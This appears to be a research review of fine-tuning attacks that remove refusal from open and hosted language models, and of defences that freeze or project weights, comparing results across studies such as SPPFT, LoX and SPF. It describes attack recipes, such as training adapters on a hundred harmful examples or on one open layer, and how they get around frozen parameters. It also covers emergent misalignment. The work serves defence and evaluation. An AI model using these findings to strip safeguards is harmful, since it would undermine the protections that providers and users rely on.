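Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. Forty examples of good advice seemed to realign the model almost at once, but most of this apparent realignment vanished when they made the good and bad answers similar in length. The model gave worse answers to innocent questions, but did not become much more willing to answer the harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark. A rank-1 adapter can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly, but this is poor evidence that it can break refusal.

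Giving the attacker fewer trainable parameters doesn't always reduce the harm, either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 models trained to write insecure code, broad misalignment was highest with rank-1 adapters and fell almost to zero as the rank rose to 64. One explanation in the paper is that a tiny adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately, so training strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. The pattern also depends on model size.

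There is some evidence in the other direction for refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. Full fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, while the rate after training a rank-32 LoRA adapter was 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure rose to 44.8%. The two methods used different learning rates and batch sizes, so rank may not explain the whole gap. Lee and colleagues' LoRA attacks also showed that LoRA gives no such protection when the training data is deliberately harmful.

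### Transplanting aligned weights

The experiments so far damage a model that refuses. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) instead tried to add refusal to a model that lacked it. They used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had safety training, and they copied selected weights from this aligned model into the unaligned one. For each test set, they kept up to 30 harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered. A transplant that restored no refusals would score 0, and one that restored all of them would score up to 30. They read all the answers by hand.

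| Pair | Test set | Refusals with aligned feed-forward weights | Refusals with aligned attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B and its base | TwinPrompt | 19 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B and its base | SGXSTest | 17 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B and its base | AdvBench | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B pair | TwinPrompt | 21 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B pair | SGXSTest | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
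| Llama-3.1-8B pair | AdvBench | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A larger test on the RealSafe pair produced 61 refusals out of 100 when feed-forward weights were transplanted and 8 when attention weights were. The advantage of feed-forward weights is large and consistent, but it partly reflects how many of them there are. Feed-forward blocks hold about twice as many parameters as attention blocks in OLMo-2-7B, and the gap is wider in both of these pairs, so transplanting them replaces much more of the model.

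Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. They started with the block that restored the most refusals, then repeatedly added whichever block helped most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but on their own they restored only 7, 3 and 10 refusals out of 30 in the RealSafe pair, and 2, 0 and 1 in the Llama pair. In two of the searches, these layers tied for first place on refusals, including one in which no block restored any. Zong and colleagues broke the ties by counting safe answers that weren't explicit refusals. In the 100-request test, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11.

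The blocks also interact, so each one doesn't contribute a fixed amount of refusal that can be added to the others. In that larger test, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. On one of the smaller test sets, refusals for the RealSafe pair fell from 24 with six blocks to 19 with all seven.

Copying the aligned feed-forward weights into the unaligned model restores much of its refusal in some cases, but for the Llama pair on SGXSTest it restored only 4 of 30 refusals. Zong and colleagues never copied unaligned weights into the aligned model, so their experiments don't test whether any block is necessary for refusal.

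### Where the methods disagree

Most of the evidence suggests that refusal depends more on feed-forward weights than on attention weights. Wei and colleagues also report that the weights important for refusal overlap less with those important for ordinary answers in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. But the studies agree partly because of where researchers looked. Kazemi and colleagues searched only for feed-forward neurons, so they could not have found an attention head that affects refusal.

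In three models with emergent misalignment, a search limited to attention heads also found a few that were necessary for much of the misbehaviour. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads in each. They then replaced the output of the top five heads with the output of the original model's heads. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed the rates much less. The test used only nine prompts.

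The studies disagree more about how deep in the model these parameters are. Zong and colleagues point to layers 8 to 11, which is consistent with the neuron Kazemi and colleagues found in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. But the neurons Kazemi and colleagues found in larger models are deeper, in layer 25 of Llama-3.1-70B and layer 40 of Qwen3-32B, and they searched only the first two-thirds of each model. Zong and colleagues' two pairs also differ from each other. In the RealSafe pair, transplanting all the weights in the second half of the layers restored 44 of 100 refusals, while transplanting the first half restored 24. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 18 of 30 refusals on TwinPrompt and the second half restored none.

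Guo and colleagues instead trace the loss of refusal to the final layers. They compared a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B model with a copy fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. At the position where the answer begins, they copied the activation vector at one layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, then measured how much of the lead of refusal words over compliant ones this restored. Copying the vector after the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost lead. Copying in the other direction removed the lead from the original model.

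That figure is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because it would be close to 100% in any case. Only a final rescaling and the output matrix follow the last layer, so copying the vector there copies the combined effect of all the earlier layers. Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights, which is better evidence. After the harmless training, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix. For answers to science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold.

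These findings may be compatible, because the experiments test different things. Transplants are used to find weights that safety training changed in a useful way, while Guo and colleagues looked for where later training causes damage. Perhaps middle layers detect a harmful request and later layers use that to produce a refusal. Guo and colleagues found that a refusal signal still builds up inside the damaged model, but a stronger signal for compliance overtakes it. Training on ten safety examples was enough to bring the ASR back to 0%, which also suggests that much of the original mechanism had survived.

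The parameters that refusal depends on may also differ from one stage of training to the next. *SafeEvo* (2026) follows Llama-3-8B through successive stages of safety training and finds that the components involved in refusal change gradually. Parameters identified in the released model could therefore be the wrong ones after an attacker has trained it further.

### Why protecting the right part may not preserve refusal

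Suppose the methods agreed perfectly about which parameters refusal depends on. Freezing those parameters could still fail, as a toy model with two weights shows. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Two paths, with weights a and b, carry h to the output, and the model refuses whenever

s = ah + bh − 0.5

is above zero. Safety training has set a to 1 and left b at 0. An unaligned version of the model has both at 0.

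| Experiment | a | b | s for a harmful request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Remove a | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Answers |
| Copy a into the unaligned model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Freeze a, train b on a harmful example | 1 | −0.62 | −0.12 | Answers |

By every test so far, refusal depends on a, which is both necessary and sufficient for it, and b contributes nothing. But if a developer freezes a, an attacker can still change b. If the model answers with probability 1/(1 + eˢ), the loss on a harmful example is log(1 + eˢ), and its gradient with respect to b is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.62 at the start. One update with a learning rate of 1 moves b from 0 to −0.62. This cancels the effect of a, which is still frozen, and the model answers the harmful request. Harmless requests are unaffected because h is 0 for them.

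Removal changes a and leaves b the same, but a freeze has to work when b changes and a doesn't, which neither removal nor transplanting tests. Wei and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in real models. When they froze the weights they had identified, fine-tuning still broke refusal in most runs. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the old ones.

Redundancy can mislead in the opposite way. If safety training had set both a and b to 1, removing either one would leave s at 0.5 and the model would still refuse. Testing one path at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* gives a real example from a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction from three groups of weights separately reduced refusal by 0.039, 0.016 and 0.148, a total of 0.203. Removing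 it from all three at once reduced refusal by 0.776.

Freezing one of two redundant paths doesn't protect refusal either. With a held at 1, the attacker only has to push b below −0.5, whether b started at 0 or 1. The freeze would work if something kept b above −0.5, or if the second path couldn't carry information about harm. In a model like OLMo-2-7B, freezing even the 3% of weights that matter most for refusal would leave about 7 billion others that the attacker could change.

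## Does freezing the parameters that carry refusal stop the attack?

Several groups have frozen part of a model and fine-tuned the rest, starting with single weights, then bands of neighbouring layers, and finally almost every layer. Freezing can protect refusal well when the fine-tuning data is harmless or contains only a handful of harmful examples, but it has failed on nearly every model tested when the data consists of only a hundred harmful examples.

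### Freezing scattered weights

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They froze the weights with the highest refusal scores and trained the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. The data was harmless, so this was a test of accidental damage, but the damage was severe:

| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 | ASR after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
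| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing 9.6% of the weights did almost nothing to stop the attack, although Wei and colleagues had broken refusal by deleting less than a third as many. They call the defence effective only when the attacker trains on ten examples and more than half of the weights are frozen, and even then the model answered 23% of harmful requests. They also don't compare this with freezing randomly chosen weights. Training a third of a model probably changes it less than training all of it, so some of the drop from 53% to 23% may have nothing to do with which weights they froze.

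They explain this by alternative pathways around the frozen weights, an idea they credit to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which is about safety training, not attacks. The researchers in that study used direct preference optimization to make a language model produce less toxic text. The model could still produce toxic text, because training had added an offset, spread over the layers, that bypassed the regions responsible for it, and the researchers could easily reactivate those regions. If safety training can go around toxic regions without removing them, an attack can presumably go around frozen refusal weights, though at this point that was only an analogy.

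### Freezing a band of layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, had more success freezing adjacent layers. (From here on, "Li and colleagues" refers to this group, not the one behind the 2026 survey.) Li and colleagues suspect that freezing scattered weights works poorly because many of those weights have more to do with understanding language than with safety.

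To find the right layers, they used a prompt template that ends with the same token for every request. The vector at that last position starts out identical for harmful and harmless requests, so any later difference must come from the layers. They drew 500 random pairs of questions and, at every layer, compared the angle between the vectors for two ordinary questions with the angle between those for an ordinary and a malicious question. The two angles are about the same in the first few layers. Somewhere in the middle, the ordinary–malicious angle becomes larger, and the gap widens before levelling off in later layers. They took the layers where the gap widens as their first estimate.

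They then located the edges of the band more precisely by multiplying all the weights in a range of layers by a constant near 1 and counting how many of 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs the model refused. Scaling layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2-7B-Chat by 1.15 raised refusals from 169 to 297, but including layer 5 as well raised them only to 189, so they chose layers 6 to 14 for that model. The same procedure gave layers 6 to 12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 11 for gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini.

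Their defence, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), trains every parameter outside this band. They tested it on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and measured how many more of them the model would answer after fine-tuning than before. These are averages over the four models, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuning data | Rise under full fine-tuning | Rise under SPPFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary examples | 25.53 | 3.51 |
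| 4,000 harmless examples whose answers begin "Sure, the answer is:" | 58.03 | 2.84 |
| 1,500 ordinary examples and 1,500 with that opening and a trigger phrase | 57.93 | 4.42 |

The effect is large and depends on which layers are frozen. With the 4,000-example dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 42.7% of the harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 6.2% after SPPFT, which froze seven layers. When Li and colleagues instead froze the 19 layers above those seven, the model answered 33.7%. When they froze the six layers below, it answered 65.8%, more than with no freezing. They also froze scattered weights chosen by Wei and colleagues' method, in the same proportion as SPPFT, and the model answered 41.9%.

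The data in that table contains no harmful requests. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* similarly claims that a model with certain safety-critical components frozen keeps its safety while adapting to new tasks.

Li and colleagues did run a harder test on two of the models. They added 50, 100 or 200 malicious examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and again measured the share of harmful requests answered:

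| Model | Malicious examples | Full fine-tuning | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 50 | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 100 | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 200 | 98.8% | 78.8% |

SPPFT does better than full fine-tuning in every row, and better than Lisa, a defence that limits how much training can change the model. But with 200 malicious examples, both models still answer most harmful requests. Li and colleagues present the results as evidence of SPPFT's potential, which is fair for 50 examples but overstates the results for 200.

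### Freezing the attack's own route

The first direct evidence for alternative pathways came from Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*. They attacked Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a single pass over 100 harmful pairs of questions and answers, and then scored every weight:

importance = |change in the weight during the attack × gradient of the loss for that weight|

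Poppi and colleagues' score estimates how much the change to each weight contributes to the attack's effect. Wei and colleagues' score is the special case in which the weight changes to zero. To check their scores, Poppi and colleagues copied the top 20% of weights from the attacked model into the original one. To find weights that matter in every language, they repeated the scoring with data in several languages and kept only the weights that ranked in the top 20% each time. For an attack in English, that left about 9% of Qwen-2's weights and nearly 20% of Llama-3.1's.

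The researchers froze those weights, then repeated the attack and the scoring. In Qwen-2, copying in the weights they had found before the freeze raised the rate of harmful answers to English requests from 0% to 31.7%, while copying in the weights they found after the freeze raised it to 30.5%. The corresponding rate fell from 23.8% to 17.5% in Arabic and rose slightly, from 29.8% to 30.8%, in Bengali.

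The new weights did nearly as much harm as the old ones, which is evidence that the attack can work about as well when the old weights are frozen. This comparison used models with transplanted weights, though, and didn't include the whole re-attacked model, which is what a customer would have. Poppi and colleagues stress that the new weights don't overlap with the old ones, but the formula guarantees this, because a frozen weight doesn't change and so its score is zero.

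### Finding the depth at which refusal recovers

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested the idea much more thoroughly. They attacked six models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B-DPO (which is built on Llama 3.1), OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. The standard attack trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices for three passes over 100 harmful examples, or 75 updates at a batch size of four.

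They first tested whether an attacked model still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. They trained a linear classifier on the original model's internal vectors and applied it unchanged to the attacked model's. The probability that it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one was between 0.750 and 0.995, where guessing would give 0.5. A classifier given only which words each request contained scored about 0.84, so vocabulary accounts for part of this result, but the classifier trained on vectors scored higher in 67 of 72 cases.

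The ability to recognise harmful requests doesn't come from safety training, either. In three base models that had no safety training, new classifiers scored 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 in the safety-trained versions. This conflicts with Li and colleagues, who saw no gap between the angles in pretrained models and concluded that safety training creates this ability. The angle between two whole vectors is a coarse measure that can easily miss a difference along one direction. If Lee and colleagues are right, freezing the layers that recognise harm may protect something the attack would not destroy anyway.

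To find where the attack disrupts refusal, Lee and colleagues next ran the original and the attacked model on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the attacked model's vectors with the original's, for the whole prompt and every token of the answer. The layers above kept their attacked weights. On Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful examples, the replacement restored almost no refusals at layer 12 (0% to 5% over three runs). It restored 77% to 91% at layer 15 and 90% to 93% at layer 18, close to the original rate.

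They call this point the transition depth, defined as the shallowest layer tested at which refusal recovers to at least half of what the original model's final-layer vectors give. Because refusal recovers in a sharp step, testing several layers is much more informative than copying vectors only after the last layer, as Guo and colleagues did. In control tests, vectors from a harmless request never brought refusal above 10%, so disturbing the attacked model isn't enough to make it refuse.

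A transition at layer 15 means that the layers above it still produce refusals when they receive undamaged input, even though the attacker trained them too. The damage that matters seems to be at layer 15 or below, so the obvious defence is to freeze those layers.

There were already some reasons for doubt. The transition depth changes with the number of harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B it averaged layer 12 after five examples and layer 17 after a hundred, in a separate set of runs. It also doesn't match the layer where the original model finishes writing its refusal direction, which was above the transition in two models and below it in two others. So the transition depth depends on the particular attack at least as much as on the model.

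### Freezing every layer up to that depth

Lee and colleagues then froze each model from layer 0 up to its own transition depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. They froze 18 of 32 layers on Llama-3.1-8B and 40 of 48 on Yi-1.5-9B. Freezing that much might weaken an attack just by leaving it less to train, so they added a matched control that froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. The ranges below cover three runs, and "unsafe" is Llama-Guard's label:

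| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack, with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, with freeze | Unsafe, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
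| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Refusal disappeared on all six models, as it had without a freeze. But Llama-Guard labelled fewer replies unsafe on every model when the layers up to the transition depth were frozen, while the matched control made little difference on most of them.

Lee and colleagues found that 30% of 1,800 replies from the frozen runs contained no refusal phrase but counted as safe, up from 7% without a freeze. These replies were fluent rather than nonsense, with a median length of 55 words, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. Measuring refusal alone therefore understates what the freeze achieved. The benefit varied widely between models, though. Of 300 replies per model, 161 were of this kind on OLMo-2-13B and only 27 on Llama-3.1-8B.

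Freezing also failed to stop the attack under full fine-tuning, so the result isn't specific to LoRA. With the same 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B frozen, refusal again ended at 0% to 1%, and 67% to 85% of replies were unsafe, compared with 96% to 98% without the freeze.

Perhaps the transition depth was simply the wrong guide and Li and colleagues' bands would have done better. Lee and colleagues tested those too, on the same four models, using full fine-tuning as SPPFT does but with 100 harmful examples and nothing else. The models had refused at least 93% of requests before the attack. This is how often they refused afterwards:

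| Model | Layers frozen | No freeze | Li and colleagues' band frozen | Equally wide band frozen higher up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Only gemma-2b-it benefited noticeably, and for that model the control band did better in one of the three runs. The location of the frozen band hardly matters here, although it mattered a lot with harmless data.

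### Where the damage goes

If the attack succeeds with layers 0 to 17 frozen, something above them must now be preventing refusal. Lee and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on Llama-3.1-8B after attacks with different numbers of frozen layers:

| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
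| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Freezing the first six layers has no effect, because the attack can still change layer 15. When the freeze also covers layer 15, the transition moves to layer 27 or 28. Inserting undamaged vectors at layer 18, 21 or 24 then no longer restores refusal, so the layers above 24 are now enough to suppress it. The unrestricted attack also changed those layers, but the model still refused when they received undamaged input.

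Copying in the other direction supports the same conclusion. Copying vectors from layer 28 of the restricted model into the original model cut the original's refusal rate from at least 93% to 0%. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left it at 78% to 85%, so the drop comes mostly from the attack rather than from fine-tuning in general.

Some of the transition's upward movement is unavoidable when a freeze fails. A frozen layer computes the same thing in both models, so copying its output changes nothing, and the transition has to be above the frozen layers. On the other five models it was often not far above them: two layers on Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, two or three on OLMo-2-13B, four on Yi-1.5-9B and four to nine on Qwen2.5-14B. Lee and colleagues found the long jump on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model on which they tried the whole series of freezes.

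They also measured how much the attack changed the weights. Over the series of freezes, the total change fell to 0.55 times that of the unrestricted attack, while the average change in each matrix the attacker could still train rose to 1.57 times its value in that attack. The remaining layers changed more to make up for the frozen ones, as weight b does in the toy model when the developer freezes a.

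In earlier work on facts, cited by Lee and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where tracing experiments locate a fact is not the best layer to edit to change that fact.

### Leaving four layers, two or one

Lee and colleagues froze everything except four layers during fine-tuning. When those were the first four (layers 0 to 3), the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 32% on all six models, and Llama-Guard labelled 50% to 95% of replies unsafe. A defence that freezes only a middle band of layers leaves the first four open to this attack.

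Four layers at the top were enough to remove most refusals on five models. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which still refused 57% to 69% of harmful requests. Lee and colleagues then went down to the last two layers, and to the last one:

| Model | Refusal, two layers open | Unsafe, two layers open | Refusal, one layer open | Unsafe, one layer open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 63–71% | 0–3% | 45–62% |
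| Tulu-3-8B | 1–4% | 8–20% | 0–4% | 51–61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6–13% | 0–3% | 7–10% | 0–3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1–6% | 39–64% | 6–11% | 29–59% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33–50% | 10–17% | 66–73% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71–78% | 0–1% | 90–96% | 0% |

Training a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices of a single layer, with roughly half a million parameters or fewer, removed nearly all refusals from Llama-3.1-8B. The same attack failed on OLMo-2-13B by both measures in all three runs. The smaller OLMo model also resisted, though less well. Nobody has explained why the OLMo models are more resistant, and with only two of them it is hard to guess whether the cause is their safety training, their architecture or something else.

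Qwen2.5-14B was an exception. It stopped refusing, but at most 3% of its replies were unsafe, so the attacker gained very little. The freeze failed to preserve refusals but could reasonably be called a success at limiting harmful output. I would not build a defence on it yet, because the unsafe rate on Tulu-3-8B was much higher with one trainable layer than with two, which suggests that these figures depend on details of the training that nobody has identified. Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether a customer could teach the model an ordinary task by training only one or two layers.

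### The range in which freezing helps

With fewer harmful examples, the freeze works on some models. Lee and colleagues compared it with the matched control at lower doses, choosing for each model a dose at which the ordinary attack still succeeded:

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, with freeze | Refusal, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
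| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, refusal stayed close to its original level with the freeze and the matched control did far worse, so the location of the frozen layers matters again. On Yi-1.5-9B, the control worked almost as well as the freeze, so the benefit there may come from having only a few layers left to train. OLMo-2-13B is missing because the ordinary attack failed on it at the two low doses tried, five and ten examples.

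Freezing the parameters is safe only for a narrow range of harmful example counts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it still worked with ten harmful examples but had failed by 25. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting such a range as one of five checks for defences of this kind.

Lee and colleagues' runs on mixed data, in which the freeze on Llama-3.1-8B held at a harmful share of 5% but not at 15%, used 100 examples in total. They also tried a share of 35%:

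| Harmful share | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, with freeze | Unsafe, with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 64–86% |

The adapter learned its ordinary task about equally well in all three cases, only slightly less well than without a freeze.

Five per cent of 100 examples is five, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the share of harmful examples from the effect of their number. A customer with 10,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, would be uploading 500 harmful ones. Li and colleagues' results hint that the share matters too, because SPPFT held harmful answers to about 8% with 50 malicious examples among 1,000 ordinary ones. But they used other models and a lower learning rate, and neither group tested a 5% share in a dataset of realistic size.

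### Why both sets of results can be right

Li and colleagues' evaluation of SPPFT included mixtures with malicious examples, but Lee and colleagues describe it as using only backdoor or ordinary instruction data. Those mixtures allow the closest comparison between the two groups' results. Both groups froze layers 11 to 15 of Phi-3-mini, trained everything else and used 100 harmful examples. Without the freeze, the attacks were about equally strong. The model answered 90.7% of harmful requests in Li and colleagues' test, and 86% to 96% of its replies were unsafe in Lee and colleagues'. With the freeze, it answered 23.3% of harmful requests in Li and colleagues' test, while 78% to 97% of its replies were unsafe in Lee and colleagues'.

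The most obvious difference is that Li and colleagues diluted the harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary ones. Fitting the ordinary examples as well may reduce the pressure during training to bypass the frozen layers. Dilution is the most likely explanation, but it isn't established, because the two groups also used different harmful examples, learning rates and judges. Even in Li and colleagues' own results, the protection breaks down at 200 malicious examples.

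The groups also assumed different attackers. Li and colleagues assume a customer who doesn't know which layers the provider has frozen and can't get openly malicious data past the provider's filter. They also recommend SPPFT to honest users who download a model and want to keep it safe while training it on their own data. The test on ordinary data, where the freeze did well, is the relevant evidence for those users.

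Lee and colleagues' attacker knows which layers are frozen and can upload harmful examples, but the attack made no use of the knowledge about layers. It used the same kind of data and the same settings on frozen and unfrozen models, and training still got around the freeze. A provider would therefore gain little by keeping the frozen layers secret, and much more from a filter that keeps the number of harmful examples down to the few that the freeze can withstand.

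## Can a defence restrict the direction of an update instead of the parameters?

The toy model has weights a and b, and it refuses a harmful request whenever a + b is above 0.5. Freezing weight a failed because the attacker could still reduce the sum by lowering b. A developer could instead leave both weights trainable and forbid any update that changes their sum. An attacker could then raise a by 0.3 and lower b by 0.3, or the reverse, and the model would still refuse.

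Geometrically, this rule keeps the update at right angles to the direction (1, 1). Several defences apply the same idea to the matrices of real models. This is harder because the defender has to find the right directions among thousands, and those directions can change as training changes the weights, since a real network isn't linear.

### The safety subspace

One way to find the directions is to compare a model before and after safety training. For each weight matrix, the difference

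V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

contains everything that safety training changed. (If the developer also taught the model to follow instructions in between, V includes that too.) A singular value decomposition splits V into a sum of simple matrices:

V = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps one input direction of the matrix, v, to one output direction, u, with a strength given by the singular value σ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and Perin and colleagues define the safety subspace as the output directions of the first few.

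Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses V to repair a model after fine-tuning. The customer trains a LoRA adapter as usual. The provider then takes the adapter's update to each matrix, D, and projects it onto the subspace. In the version that Lee and colleagues built for their tests, the projection is

D′ = CD, where C = VVᵀ / σ₁²

Multiplying by C leaves the part of D whose output lies along u₁ unchanged. It scales the part along any other direction uᵢ by (σᵢ/σ₁)², so if σᵢ is half of σ₁, that part shrinks to a quarter of its size. It removes any part outside V's directions. The provider replaces D with D′ only where the two point in sufficiently different directions, so a matrix whose update was already mostly inside the subspace keeps its original update.

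The reasoning behind this has a gap, because an update inside the safety subspace can either strengthen safety or reverse it. Adding −V, which lies entirely inside the subspace, would completely undo safety training. Most later methods do the opposite of Safe LoRA and keep updates out of the directions associated with safety.

### Strengthening the safety directions before release

Perin and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the strongest terms of V. To test this, they gave Llama-2-7B four amounts of safety training, from 22,500 to 65,600 preference examples, and fine-tuned each version on maths problems. They measured what share of each model's total change from its unaligned version lay in the safety subspace. The share fell in every case and tended to fall furthest in the models that lost the most safety.

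That is only suggestive. The share can fall even if fine-tuning never touches the safety directions, because changes elsewhere make the total larger.

Their defence, LoX, makes the safety directions stronger in advance:

W(LoX) = W(unaligned) + V + α × (the k strongest terms of V)

In LoX, k is the smallest number of terms that, added to the unaligned model on their own, bring its attack success rate within one percentage point of the aligned model's. For the version with the most safety training, k was 6. With α at 1.25, LoX scales those six terms to 2.25 times their original strength and leaves the others unchanged. LoX needs no training. The developer applies it once before release, so it is the only method in this group that could also help an open-weight model.

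| Fine-tuning data | ASR without LoX | ASR with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 10 examples that put obedience first | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

Accuracy on the maths problems was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without, so the model could still learn. The drop from 63% to 9% is impressive for an edit of six terms per matrix, but the attack was fairly mild, since 100 harmful examples took most of the models in earlier sections above 90%. LoX is also much less effective against the obedience examples. And if the unaligned model is public, as Llama-2-7B is, an attacker can avoid LoX by starting from that model.

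### Removing the conflicting part of each update

Zhang and colleagues take the safety directions from gradients instead of finished weights, and measure them afresh during training. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), computes two gradients at each step. One comes from a batch of the customer's data. The other comes from a single example in which the model declines to explain how to bypass safety checks. If the two gradients agree (their inner product is zero or positive), training proceeds as usual. If they conflict, SPF decomposes the safety gradient for each matrix, collects its k strongest output directions as the columns of U, and removes them from the customer's gradient G:

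G′ = G − UUᵀG

Zhang and colleagues had two reasons to expect that a few directions and a few refusal examples would be enough. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten directions hold 85% of the energy (the sum of squared singular values) of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for a maths gradient and 35% for a gradient from database queries. Removing those ten directions should therefore eliminate most of the conflict while affecting little of the customer's task. The directions from a single refusal example also overlap by more than 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those from a full batch.

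These are the attack success rates after five passes over 100 harmful examples:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% |

When the training data was maths problems, Llama answered 84.7% correctly after SPF and 84.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Longer training weakened the four other training-stage defences in the comparison, but not SPF.

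They also prove a bound. A step at right angles to the safety gradient leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order, and what remains is at most

½ × L × (learning rate)² × (size of the projected gradient)²

where L limits how sharply the safety loss can curve. With small steps the drift stays small. But a customer of a fine-tuning service can often raise the learning rate, and the bound grows with its square.

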